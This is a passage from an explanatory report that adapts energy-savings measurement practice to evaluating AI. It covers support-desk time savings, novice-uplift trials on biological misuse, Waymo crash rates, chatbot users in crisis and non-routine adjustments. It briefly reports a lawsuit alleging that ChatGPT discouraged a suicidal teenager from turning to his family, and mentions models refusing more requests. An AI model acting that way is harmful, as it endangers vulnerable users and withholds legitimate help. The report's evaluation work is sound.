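Because this case is invented, we know the reasons for the difference. Some of the assistant's replies are wrong or incomplete, so an extra 1,000 customers write again each week. Each takes 12 minutes to answer, which adds 200 hours a week. The agents also take longer breaks between tasks, which add an hour a week per agent, or another 200 hours in total. The email trial missed both effects because timing stopped when an agent sent the reply.

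The company also expects 25 percent more requests next year and wants to know how many agents it will need. It has no records of such a busy desk, with or without the assistant, so it simulates one. It calibrates the model to this year's hours and waiting times, then increases the number of requests. The model gives 10,500 hours of work a week without the assistant and 9,750 with it, a saving of 750 hours, or about 19 full-time agents. The saving is more than 400 hours partly because of the extra requests and partly because the model assumes that agents on a busier desk will stop taking longer breaks. If they keep taking longer breaks, the saving will be only 500 hours.

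| Approach | Weekly saving | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Timing emails with and without the assistant | 800 hours, ± 100 | Does the assistant help agents reply faster? |
| Comparing the whole desk with its own past | 400 hours, ± 250 | How much working time did the desk save this year? |
| Simulating a busier desk | 750 hours, or 500 if the longer breaks continue | How many fewer agents will the company need next year? |

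All three estimates can be correct, but using one to answer a question meant for another could lead to a bad decision. A manager who relied on the email trial might cut 20 full-time jobs when the desk has saved only 10 jobs' worth of time.

### When a second boundary is worth the cost

Reporting the results for emails alongside those for the whole desk shows how much of the gain on emails doesn't carry over to the desk as a whole. If the company saw only the 400-hour figure, it might decide that the assistant is mediocre and replace it. Seeing both, it would know that the assistant speeds up replies and could look for the missing hours. Counting repeat emails would explain half of those hours, and the company could then try to reduce wrong answers. Publishing both figures also makes it harder for a vendor to report only the more flattering one.

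A real company could not be sure that the boundary caused the whole difference, because the email trial took its counterfactual from random assignment and the whole-desk estimate took its counterfactual from the desk's own past. If customers' problems had become easier in the second year, the estimated saving for the whole desk would be too high and the true difference even larger. The company could avoid this by giving the assistant to a random half of its teams first, then comparing both minutes per email and total hours between the two halves.

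The second measurement is worth paying for if it could change a decision. Suppose an hour of an agent's time costs $30 and the licences cost $120,000 a year. Saving 400 hours a week is then worth $600,000 over 50 working weeks. Even 150 hours, the bottom of the range, is worth $225,000, so the company doesn't need another study just to decide whether to renew the licences. But if it is deciding how many people to employ, the difference between 400 and 800 hours matters a great deal.

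Small projects often can't afford a second measurement. A desk with 10 agents and the same percentage saving would gain $30,000 a year, so measurement could cost at most $3,000 under EVO's 10 percent guide. Bonneville accepts engineering calculations and on-site checks in place of full energy metering for projects that save less than 400,000 kWh a year, which is $40,000 at 10 cents per kWh.

EVO gives the example of a larger project expected to save $100,000 a year. Basic measurement costs $5,000 and has a margin of error of $25,000. It may be worth spending a total of $10,000 on measurement to narrow the margin to $7,000, but not $20,000. EVO accepts higher measurement costs for prototypes because the results will also inform later projects. A company that tries an AI assistant on one desk before buying it for 5,000 employees has the same reason to spend more on measurement.

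### Where the criteria fail for AI

In its advice on common projects, the U.S. Department of Energy proposes isolation for 30 of 31 measures, from boilers to irrigation, assuming that they don't affect one another. Engineers generally know which equipment such a project changes. A general-purpose AI assistant can change many tasks at once, including some that nobody planned. The support agents might also use it to summarize calls, translate messages and look up company policy, none of which the email trial covers. A separate trial for each use would be expensive and could miss how they interact, since a good call summary may make the next email quicker to write.

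Under EVO's criteria, interacting effects call for whole-facility measurement or simulation. A saving of about 5 percent calls for isolation or simulation, because it is too small to detect reliably in monthly totals. Only simulation meets both criteria, but human work is hard to model.

A better solution is often to keep the wide boundary and randomly choose which teams or branches get the assistant, then compare them with the rest. This takes many teams. If their output varies with a standard deviation of 6 percent, comparing 10 teams with 10 others gives a margin of error of almost 5 percentage points, about as large as the desk's saving. Comparing 50 with 50 reduces the margin to 2 points. EVO's criteria don't cover this design because they are for individual sites. A company with one small desk cannot use this design.

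Quality is also harder to measure than electricity. EVO treats utility-meter readings as completely accurate because they determine the bill, but a support desk has no comparable meter for solved problems. To stop a project from saving energy by making a building worse, EVO says the plan should record minimum conditions, such as temperature and light level. The support desk could set minimums for the accuracy of a sample of replies and the share of customers who don't write again. These measures would be less reliable than a thermometer that both contractor and tenant can read, because two graders may disagree about a reply and a customer who doesn't write again may have given up.

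A change in quality can also make the old baseline unsuitable. Bonneville Power Administration describes a public hall whose fans supplied less fresh air than the current code required for new installations. The owner planned to increase ventilation and install more efficient controls, so the fans' existing energy use was too low for a fair comparison. The engineers therefore compared the project with a hypothetical system that supplied enough air. Similarly, if the AI assistant's replies are more thorough than the agents' old ones, the company should compare them with equally thorough replies written by hand. If those would take 18 minutes instead of 15, the saving per email doubles from 3 minutes to 6. But no outside standard defines a thorough reply, so the company could make the saving look larger or smaller by changing its definition.

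## Measuring harm: misuse trials, crash rates and incident counts

An AI system adds to harm only if some of the harm would not have happened without it, so a claim about harm needs a counterfactual baseline, just as a claim about savings does. Evidence about harm is harder to get. The company with the support desk could try its AI assistant on thousands of real emails, but nobody can stage thousands of attacks, and some of the harms that worry people most have never happened.

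Rare outcomes also require very large trials. Suppose 5 percent of people complete a task without AI and 10 percent complete it with AI. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. If the rates were 0.5 and 1 percent, it would need about 4,700 in each group. Researchers therefore measure something more common than the harm itself, such as whether a novice finishes a laboratory task, and then have to argue that this measure is related to the harm.

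### Caution in the opposite direction

The conservative principle in energy measurement protects the customer by favoring low estimates of savings. When the claim concerns harm, the possible victims need protection, so the cautious assumption is the one that gives the larger estimate.

If an energy saving is too small to distinguish from zero, the building's owner can decline to pay for it. But a developer who assumes an AI model doesn't help attackers because a trial was inconclusive is taking a risk with other people's safety.

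When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it switched on extra protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons, as it explains in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, Anthropic writes that it is still difficult to say with full confidence whether a model can give this help, and that it has "conservatively treated" its recent models as if they can.

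*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes a stricter rule that Amazon used for its own trial. An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, amounted to at least 10 percent of the scale, and appeared both when people wrote new plans with the model and when they used it to revise old ones. Each requirement makes a false alarm less likely but increases the chance of missing a real effect. That would suit an energy evaluator who doesn't want to overstate a saving, but it means that finding no material uplift is weak evidence that a model is safe.

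A higher estimate of harm isn't always the safer choice, though. Filters that block dangerous biology questions can also block legitimate research, and overestimating the risk of driverless cars could keep human drivers on the road where driverless cars would be safer.

### Stand-ins for attackers

Researchers who run misuse trials can't recruit the people they are most concerned about. Paskov and colleagues report that the trials rely on students, professionals or other substitutes, whose motives and constraints differ from those of real attackers. A student paid by the hour may give up on a problem that a determined attacker would work on for a year. But a real attacker would have to obtain materials and avoid the police, which most trials leave out.

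The effect of AI also depends on how skilled the user is. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, while organized groups can combine that information with skills and equipment they already have. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of success from 1 to 2 percent and a skilled group's from 40 to 44 percent. The novice's chance doubles and the group's rises by only a tenth, but AI adds four times as much risk per attempt for the group as for the novice. A trial that tested only novices would not measure the group's larger increase in risk.

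Trials also cover only a few of the ways to cause harm. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one pathway doesn't rule out uplift on others.

### Novices in the laboratory

Two trials tested whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. Both used safe substitutes for dangerous tasks and compared beginners who had AI and the internet with beginners who had only the internet.

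*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They had about three days to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

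After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had succeeded. The paper gives the control group's total as three, but its figures for each attempt add up to two. The researchers helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the much larger trial, which the research organization Active Site ran over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI. The tasks modeled steps in producing a virus, but used a harmless one. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The control group could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked on their devices and on the network. Only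 4 of its 76 members later reported using AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Sixty-nine percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the group without AI, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish.

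The trial was too small for such low success rates. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the control group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So they combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

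An energy evaluator would credit no saving on this evidence, since the range includes the possibility of no effect, but a safety evaluator should plan for the upper end, a success rate about 2.6 times as high, at least until a larger trial narrows the range. Even that may be too low for current systems. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill in using them are improving.

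A trial can also be uninformative because the task is too easy. Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people in 2024 and saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Romero-Severson and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. They recommend tasks that few people can complete without AI, but the results from Active Site show that a task is also uninformative if it is so hard that hardly anyone completes it even with AI. Measuring progress step by step, as Hong and colleagues did, helps whether the task is too easy or too hard.

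### Written answers and plans

AI makes a larger difference when people work only at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent range 2.63 to 6.87). The gap between this figure and the laboratory figure of 1.4 does not measure the effect of working in a laboratory, because the participants, tasks and scores also differed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing such estimates directly. But the contrast suggests that a beginner's accuracy on computer tasks is a poor guide to what they can do in a laboratory.

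In most of the developers' own trials, participants write plans, which experts then grade. Besides Amazon's, recent examples include Anthropic's virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview and chemistry trial of Claude Mythos 5, and a trial in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

| Model tested | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's pre-release model | 527 people with limited training, across four types of weapon | Internet search | No material uplift in biology; material uplift only for radiological weapons |
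| Claude Mythos Preview | 28 PhD-level biologists | Internet alone (6 people) and Claude Opus 4.6 (10) | Significantly better than the internet alone; 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 10 PhD chemists | Internet alone (3 people) | "Significant uplift" |
| Beam | 20 people without a science education | Kimi K3, an existing open model | Average score of 0.4, compared with 6.6 for Kimi K3 |

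Amazon's results show the difference between a model's ability and its uplift. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19 percent of the biology plans and 69 percent of the chemistry plans that people wrote with its help. But neither field met the rule for material uplift, which depends on how much better those plans were than plans written with a search engine.

The Anthropic trials had small control groups, and results from three or six people may depend heavily on who those people were. For the biology trial of Claude Mythos 5, the company lists five teams with the model and no control group. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but they had to estimate how they would have done without AI, as the civil servants did in their Copilot diaries.

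Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. The same logic applies to not paying for a second energy measurement that couldn't affect a decision. Skipping the trials is reasonable as long as the company keeps its protections in place and doesn't later cite the missing trial as a reason to remove them.

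### The internet alone or existing AI as the baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)* quotes a definition of uplift studies as comparisons with "status quo tools", such as internet search. For many people the status quo now includes AI, so the definition allows two baselines. Suppose 5 percent of novices complete a task with the internet alone, 20 percent with an AI model that anyone can already download, and 22 percent with a new model. The new model adds 17 percentage points compared with the internet alone and 2 compared with the downloadable model.

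Reflection AI compared Beam with Kimi K3 to find out whether releasing Beam would add to existing risk. Withholding a model does little good if attackers can get equally useful help elsewhere. Energy evaluators similarly count only the additional savings when old lighting is due for replacement anyway.

The internet baseline is useful because it shows how much AI has added in total. Suppose two companies release equally capable models, and each compares its own with the other's. Both correctly find that their model adds nothing, even though together the models have raised novices' success rate from 5 to 20 percent. Regulators writing rules for all developers and governments deciding how much to spend on defenses against biological attacks need to know about this 15-point increase. The internet baseline also makes it easier to notice a series of small increases, which one expert interviewed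 by Paskov and colleagues called a "boiling frog" problem.

When a trial uses an existing AI model as its baseline, the result depends on which model is chosen. In Anthropic's virology trials, people using Claude Mythos Preview made 2.3 fewer critical errors than those using Opus 4.6, but only 1.3 fewer than those using the older Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 group worked under slightly different conditions, and with 10 to 12 people per group, chance could also explain much of the difference. The baseline should also be a model that attackers could use, so a closed model that refuses dangerous requests is a poor baseline for an open one whose safeguards users can remove.

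Reflection AI's trial had no internet-only group, but the company still concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices, since nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. Those zeros are some evidence for the conclusion, because people who score zero with AI could not have scored lower without it. But one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate of almost 40 percent, and a single participant earned about 85 percent of the Kimi K3 group's points. Beam also refuses more high-risk biology requests than most of the open models that Reflection AI tested, so its lower score may partly reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability.

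A trial can include both baselines, as Anthropic's did for Claude Mythos Preview, but it then needs at least three groups, and these trials already struggle to recruit enough people for two. A developer with limited money that is deciding on a single release could reasonably put most participants into the comparison with existing AI, as long as governments or independent researchers regularly repeat the comparison with the internet alone.

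### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driverless taxis provide far more data than misuse trials, because the cars are already on the road and human drivers crash often enough to allow a comparison. Waymo reports that its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths over 271 million miles than the number estimated for human drivers over the same miles.

That estimate has to allow for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers in a county have 3 crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs, and do 20 percent of their driving downtown. Their average is 1.4. If they did 80 percent of their driving downtown, as a robotaxi fleet does, their average would be 2.6. A fleet with 1.4 crashes per million miles therefore has 46 percent fewer crashes than human drivers would have on the same mix of streets, even though its rate equals the county average.

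Waymo's researchers adjust their human benchmark to match where the company's cars drive. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type*, built the benchmark from crashes of passenger vehicles on surface streets in the areas where Waymo operates. They left out freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile and would have made human drivers look safer than they are on city streets. When a fleet starts to use freeways, its benchmark has to include them.

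Unreported crashes distort counts of minor damage more than counts of serious injuries. The US road safety agency estimates that about 60 percent of crashes that only damage property are not reported to police, compared with 32 percent of those that injure someone (Blincoe and colleagues, *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes*, 2023). Robotaxi companies, meanwhile, have to report many small collisions that human drivers would settle between themselves. Suppose police record 400 property-damage crashes per 100 million miles of human driving, while a robotaxi company reports 450 over the same distance. If police hear about only 40 percent of such crashes, the human total is 1,000, and the robotaxis have 55 percent fewer.

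Leaving out this correction for unreported crashes is more cautious, because a lower human benchmark makes the cars look worse. If the cars still crash less often than human drivers, that result doesn't depend on a guess about unreported crashes. The correction should have little effect on Waymo's figure for serious crashes, since police learn about most of them.

Insurance claims offer a partial check that doesn't rely on police reports. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those of human drivers. Waymo had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries. Compared with people driving newer cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, which suggests that Waymo's results are not due only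 to its cars being new. But liability claims can miss crashes that a robotaxi helps to cause. For example, if it brakes for no reason and another car runs into it, the other driver may get all the blame.

Critics can also object that the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. A city that wants to know whether robotaxis will reduce injuries should include those drivers, since they are on its roads, but a careful driver deciding whether to drive or take a robotaxi should exclude them. Waymo employees took part in both studies, so neither is fully independent. The miles were driven mostly in warm cities and with many versions of the software.

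Crash rates per mile can overstate the benefit of replacing a car trip with a robotaxi trip. Suppose a robotaxi drives 3 miles empty to pick up someone who would otherwise have driven 5 miles. If it has 80 percent fewer crashes per mile than the human driver, it has only 68 percent fewer per trip, because it drives 8 miles instead of 5. If the passenger would otherwise have taken a train, the robotaxi may have added risk.

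Even Waymo's 271 million miles are not quite enough to show that its cars reduce deaths. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was below the US average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Any death would raise the number of miles required. The evidence that Waymo's cars reduce injuries is strong, but the claim that they reduce deaths still relies partly on assuming that deaths fall along with serious injuries.

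### Incident counts and chatbot users in crisis

Incident databases list cases of harm but don't measure how much AI is used, so they have no equivalent of the miles driven used to calculate crash rates. The AI Incident Database, for example, collects reports of harm involving AI, many of them from the news. If the number of entries doubles in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, but more people may also have used it, or journalists may have paid more attention. If the number of users tripled while incidents doubled, the rate per user fell by a third.

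Dividing by the number of users still doesn't give the harm that AI added. For that, an evaluator also needs the rate among similar people without the system:

added harm = users × (rate with the system − rate without it)

*Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. The estimate gives a rate as well as a count, and it shows that the company has to handle such conversations well, but it doesn't show how many of these people ChatGPT made worse, because many were in distress before they opened it.

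Some may also have benefited from the conversation. Suppose a chatbot helps 20,000 of a million people in crisis and harms 10,000. It helps twice as many people as it harms, but only those it harms are likely to appear in the news or in court. A crisis that a chatbot prevented, like energy that a building did not use, can't be observed directly.

A better comparison would be between the chatbot use of people who had a crisis and that of similar people who didn't, although heavy use may be a symptom of distress rather than its cause. A company introducing a new safeguard could also give it to a random half of users first and compare how often conversations go badly in the two groups. This would measure the effect of the safeguard rather than the chatbot, but the company's decision is usually about the safeguard. Such a trial would be hard to defend if the safeguard were already known to work.

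A single case can prove causation without a crash rate if the record is detailed enough. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Investigators could conclude that pulling over had made her injuries worse without comparing the robotaxi with human drivers. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and also accused the company of misrepresenting safety information.

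Chat logs can provide similar detail, but the cause is harder to establish because a person's decision comes between the chatbot's words and the harm. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denies responsibility. The logs can show what the chatbot wrote, but a court also has to consider what else was happening in his life and whether he would have found help otherwise.

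A company doesn't have to wait for that judgment, or for a reliable rate, before fixing a fault found in the logs. If a chatbot tells a teenager to hide suicidal thoughts, the effort of correcting it is small compared with the harm of even one death. Withdrawing the chatbot is a different decision, because it would also remove any help other users receive, and a single case provides no information about those users.

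## Unrelated changes during the measurement: non-routine events and adjustments

Measuring a saving or a harm can take months or years, and other things change in the meantime. Waymo's crash record covers many versions of its software, and Microsoft added functions to Copilot during the UK government's trial. Buildings change too, as when a tenant moves out, a factory adds a shift, or a hospital buys a scanner that uses a lot of electricity. Energy engineers call such a change a non-routine event if it alters a site's energy use, has nothing to do with the efficiency project, and isn't covered by the variables in the baseline model. They call the correction they make to the baseline a non-routine adjustment.

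EVO's *IPMVP Application Guide on Non-Routine Events & Adjustments* (2020) warns that reported savings can be badly wrong if engineers overlook such events or adjust for them improperly. The guide appeared during the COVID-19 pandemic, which EVO's chairman called one of the most far-reaching non-routine events of recent times. An office that installed new lamps in early 2020 and then stood empty would have used far less electricity, mostly because nobody was there.

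### A server room that hides a saving

Take an office building whose owner has upgraded the cooling system. After correction for the weather, the baseline is 1,050 MWh, but the meter shows 1,080, so the upgrade seems to have wasted 30 MWh. However, a tenant opened a server room at the start of the year, and it used 60 MWh. With the server room but without the upgrade, the building would have used 1,110 MWh, so the upgrade saved 30:

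(1,050 + 60) − 1,080 = 30 MWh

The 60 MWh adjustment is twice the saving, so the result depends heavily on whether that figure is right. If the servers used only 25 MWh, the upgrade increased energy use by 5 MWh. The adjustment may also be too small, because servers give off heat. If the old cooling system would have needed another 15 MWh to remove that heat, the baseline rises to 1,125 MWh and the saving to 45 MWh.

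### From detection to adjustment

SBW Consulting's *Potential Analytics for Non-Routine Adjustments* (2018), written for the Bonneville Power Administration, describes a procedure for handling non-routine events. Engineers establish that something has changed and decide whether the change is material (large enough to justify a correction). They then work out whether it is temporary or permanent, whether it adds or removes energy use, and whether its effect is constant or varies. The answers determine how they measure the effect and adjust the baseline.

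Site staff identify most events, according to *Non-routine adjustments*, a review of current practice (Earni and Therkelsen, 2020). But staff on a large site can't easily keep track of every change, so engineers also look for unexpected patterns in the meter data. In one of SBW Consulting's examples, a building used 17 percent less electricity than predicted between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. for two weeks in May. An engineer can read the dates and hours off a chart but has to ask someone at the building what caused the drop.

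Deciding what is material takes judgment. Phillips (2018), who chaired EVO's committee for the protocol, says one employee's new desk fan probably doesn't justify an adjustment, but a four-month increase in the number of occupants does. SBW Consulting recommends writing a threshold into the measurement plan. A threshold set as a percentage of the baseline can miss changes that are large compared with the saving. The server room's energy use was less than 6 percent of the office's baseline, so a 10 percent threshold would let engineers ignore it, even though it used twice as much energy as the upgrade saved. Earni and Therkelsen suggest also considering the expected saving and the model's uncertainty.

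Sometimes an adjustment makes the savings estimate less accurate. If an event changed energy use by 5 MWh and engineers can estimate that change only to within 10 MWh, it may be better not to adjust for it. But ten such events in the same direction add up to 50 MWh, and engineers who test each one separately would ignore them all.

Temporary events are the easiest to handle. Engineers can drop the affected days if they have a good reason and remove no more than 25 percent of the data, a limit from ASHRAE's Guideline 14. They can ignore a temporary event if it starts and ends between the baseline and reporting periods. A permanent change such as the server room requires an estimate. The servers' own energy use may be nearly constant and so simple to add to the baseline, but the energy needed to cool them varies with the weather.

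The best estimate would come from a separate meter on the server room. Without one, engineers can compare the building's main meter readings from before and after the room opened, at similar temperatures. An increase of 7 kilowatts around the clock comes to about 61 MWh a year. SBW Consulting cites a ranking that places this kind of comparison high in quality and low in cost, and calculations based on assumptions low in both. The comparison only works if nothing else changed at the same time. If the server room had opened in the same week as the new cooling system, the meter would have shown only their combined effect.

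Non-routine events add to an uncertainty that can already be large. Gallagher, Leahy and colleagues (2018), in *Development and application of a machine learning supported methodology*, estimated that a project at an industrial site had saved 604,527 kWh, with an uncertainty of 57 percent at 68 percent confidence. At 90 percent confidence, the margin of error would be more than 90 percent of the saving, so reporting the saving to the nearest kilowatt-hour greatly overstates its precision.

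### A hotel in quarantine

The New South Wales Office of Energy and Climate Change's *PIAM&V Method Application Requirements for Non-Routine Events and Adjustments* (2022) shows how strict rules for adjustments work in practice, using the case of a Sydney hotel. The hotel replaced its chiller in December 2019 and became a quarantine hotel at the end of March 2020. It then had fewer guests, who had to stay in their rooms, and it held no conferences. The new chiller used much less electricity than the old one, but the meter readings alone couldn't show how much of the drop was due to the new equipment.

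The state's rules limit what engineers can do about such an event. They should first consider waiting until it is over. If they can't identify its cause, they can't adjust for it. They may drop the affected data only if the event takes up no more than a quarter of the measurement period, and the hotel's quarantine took up more. The engineers were left with comparing two short periods unaffected by the pandemic: nine weeks between the installation and the quarantine, and 11 weeks from a similar season with the old chiller. They kept public health orders and occupancy records as evidence of the event.

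The resulting models are weak. The later one has a typical error of 19.9 percent, just under the limit of 20. The engineers used the kitchen's cold-water consumption as a stand-in for the number of guests. Higher water use goes with lower electricity use in the model of the old chiller but with higher electricity use in the model of the new one, so it is doubtful that water consumption is a good measure of how busy the hotel was.

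The engineers calculated a saving of 56,140 kWh for a normal year. This was almost seven times the 8,236 kWh they would have calculated without a factor that gave partial credit for weeks outside the range of conditions in the models. The rules permit the factor, so the hotel could claim the larger figure. Agreeing on rules beforehand makes it harder to choose a method because of the result it gives, but these rules still allowed a choice that greatly changed the result.

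### Searching the meter data automatically

Checking thousands of buildings by hand would be slow and expensive, so researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory automated part of the work. The method of Touzani, Ravache and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Change Detection of Building Energy Consumption*, starts with a baseline model that predicts what the building would have used each hour without the project. It then gives each day a dissimilarity score, which is high when predicted and actual use differ a lot:

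score = gap × 2 ÷ (1 + e^c)

The gap is the square root of the sum of the squared hourly differences. The number c measures whether the two curves rise and fall together, from 1 if they move in step to −1 if they move in opposite directions. The formula multiplies the gap by about 0.54 when c is 1 and by about 1.46 when c is −1. In one illustration, actual use is 360 kWh below the prediction on each of two days. The score is about 40 for the day when the curves have the same shape and about 180 for the day when their shapes differ. An ordinary saving often lowers the curve without changing its shape much, while a shift in working hours changes the shape.

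A second algorithm searches the daily scores for change points, the dates on which their average or spread shifts, and divides the year at those dates. More divisions always fit the data better, so the algorithm adds a penalty for each one and chooses the set with the lowest sum of fitting error and penalties. It shouldn't flag a steady saving, because the saving affects the score by a similar amount every day.

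Touzani and colleagues tested the method on simulated data from eight schools and offices, for which they knew the true savings. They added events such as cooling failures and longer working hours, and treated two public holidays as short events. A date counted as found if the method flagged a day within two days of it. The method found 28 of the 31 dates, with a range of 75 to 100 percent across buildings. However, 23 of the 51 dates it flagged were false alarms, with a range of 20 to 70 percent across buildings. Searching the daily energy totals without a baseline model found only 8 of the 31 dates and produced 80 false alarms.

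The project itself may cause some false alarms. An efficient cooling system saves most of its energy in hot weather, so the rise in savings at the start of summer can look like an unrelated event. An engineer who adjusted for it would remove part of the saving. Touzani and colleagues therefore want a person to check every flagged date. That person also has to decide whether the event was unusual. A school that opens every summer doesn't need an adjustment just because the model assumed it would close.

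Once an engineer has confirmed an event, the method removes the affected days, fits a model to the remaining days and predicts what the building would have used without the event. This brought the estimated savings close to the true ones:

| Simulated building and main event | True saving | Estimate without adjustment | Estimate with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco office, fewer occupants | 10.8% | 22.7% | 10.2% |
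| Phoenix office, more plugged-in equipment | 5.1% | −3.8% | 5.8% |
| Miami school, classes during the summer vacation | 8.6% | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| Phoenix school, cooling failure | 13.7% | 16.6% | 13.1% |

Without an adjustment, the school with broken cooling appears to have saved more energy than it did. Adjusting for the events kept the error to at most 0.7 percentage points in all eight buildings. Touzani and colleagues call this a best case because they knew exactly when each event began and ended. In real buildings the dates are less certain, and a long event leaves less unaffected data for the model.

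Another Lawrence Berkeley paper, *Detecting the undetected*, lists the frequency and size of non-routine events among the basic open questions, along with how to tell them from ordinary variation. Nine of the 26 projects in the Connecticut pilot had irregular patterns, which suggests that such events aren't rare. Researchers are still working on detection, for example in *A hybrid statistical-engineering approach to enhance the performance of non-routine event detection*, published in June 2026.

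### When the adjuster has a stake in the result

Phillips warned in 2018 that non-routine adjustments are open to abuse. The person who calculates them often works for the company that carried out the project, and may gain from a good result. Adjustments can result in a reported saving even when the energy bill rose. That is sometimes justified, as with the server room, so a customer can't dismiss a claim just because the bill went up.

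An adjuster can bias the result by leaving out some changes, even if every figure in the calculation is accurate. Suppose another tenant left the office building during the year, which reduced energy use by 40 MWh. The full adjustment is then 60 − 40 = 20 MWh, so the adjusted baseline is 1,070 MWh and the upgrade increased energy use by 10 MWh. A contractor who mentions only the server room can still claim a saving of 30 MWh. The contractor has good reason to look for changes that raised energy use, but not for changes that lowered it.

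Phillips recommends that the parties carefully define which changes qualify for an adjustment, base cautious assumptions on real data or accepted industry values, and have a third party carry out or at least review the measurement. If the server room used between 50 and 70 MWh, a cautious contractor would add 50 and claim a saving of 20. For the departed tenant, the contractor would use the higher estimate.

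Unexpected changes that qualify for an adjustment are hard to define in advance, but the parties can agree on a threshold and the evidence needed. They can also require the adjuster to look for both rises and falls in energy use. Automated detection helps because it flags both, regardless of who benefits.

### Changes during a trial of AI

Randomized trials avoid many of these problems, because an outside event such as a flood of complaints should affect both groups alike. But the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 described several changes that affect the two groups differently.

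The AI model can change during the measurement. One expert noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests while keeping the same name, and the earlier version was no longer available. Providers can also change the safety filters, hidden instructions or connected tools without announcing it. If a model saves 10 minutes per task before an update and 20 afterwards, the average saving in a trial split evenly between the two will be 15 minutes, which is correct for the period but not for either version. An update that reaches some participants before others is worse, because people in the same group are then testing different systems.

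Members of the control group may use AI anyway. Suppose AI raises the success rate on a task from 10 to 30 percent. If a fifth of the control group secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the group given AI, the control group's success rate rises to 14 percent, and the measured effect falls from 20 percentage points to 16. One expert contrasted this with drug trials, in which the control group usually can't get the drug. Researchers can block AI tools, as Active Site did in its laboratory trial, or let participants admit afterwards, without penalty, that they used AI. Rewarding participants for good results makes a trial more realistic but also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

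Some experts suggested removing people who broke the rules. That can introduce a new bias, because those who turned to AI may have been struggling, and the control group would look more capable without them. It seems safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and correct for the share who used AI. Here, 16 ÷ 0.8 gives the original 20 points. The Michigan economists used similar arithmetic for households that ignored their encouragement.

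Participants also get better at using AI. One expert said a study repeated with the same people six months later would give different results because they would know the technology better. Researchers can measure skill at the start, give everyone the same training or report results separately by skill. But people gain much of this skill by using the system, so removing its effect completely would leave out part of the benefit.

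Gradual changes are easy to miss. Earni and Therkelsen note that an upturn in the local economy can slowly raise a building's energy use until it distorts the savings estimate. A search for sudden changes may not detect this. For AI, the reference point also shifts gradually as free models improve and ordinary software gains AI functions. Suppose a developer adds protections only if a new model raises novices' success rate by at least 10 percentage points over existing AI. Five successive models that each add 4 points would all stay below the threshold, although together they add 20. Evaluators can measure the total only if they keep one reference point fixed. If that reference point is work without AI, they need participants who are willing to work without it.

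### Programmers who don't want to work without AI

METR (2026) had trouble finding such people when it repeated its trial of experienced programmers. In the original trial, in early 2025, programmers had taken 19 percent longer with AI. The new trial began in August 2025 with 10 of the original 16 participants and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR again randomly chose which tasks they could do with AI.

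| Participants | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
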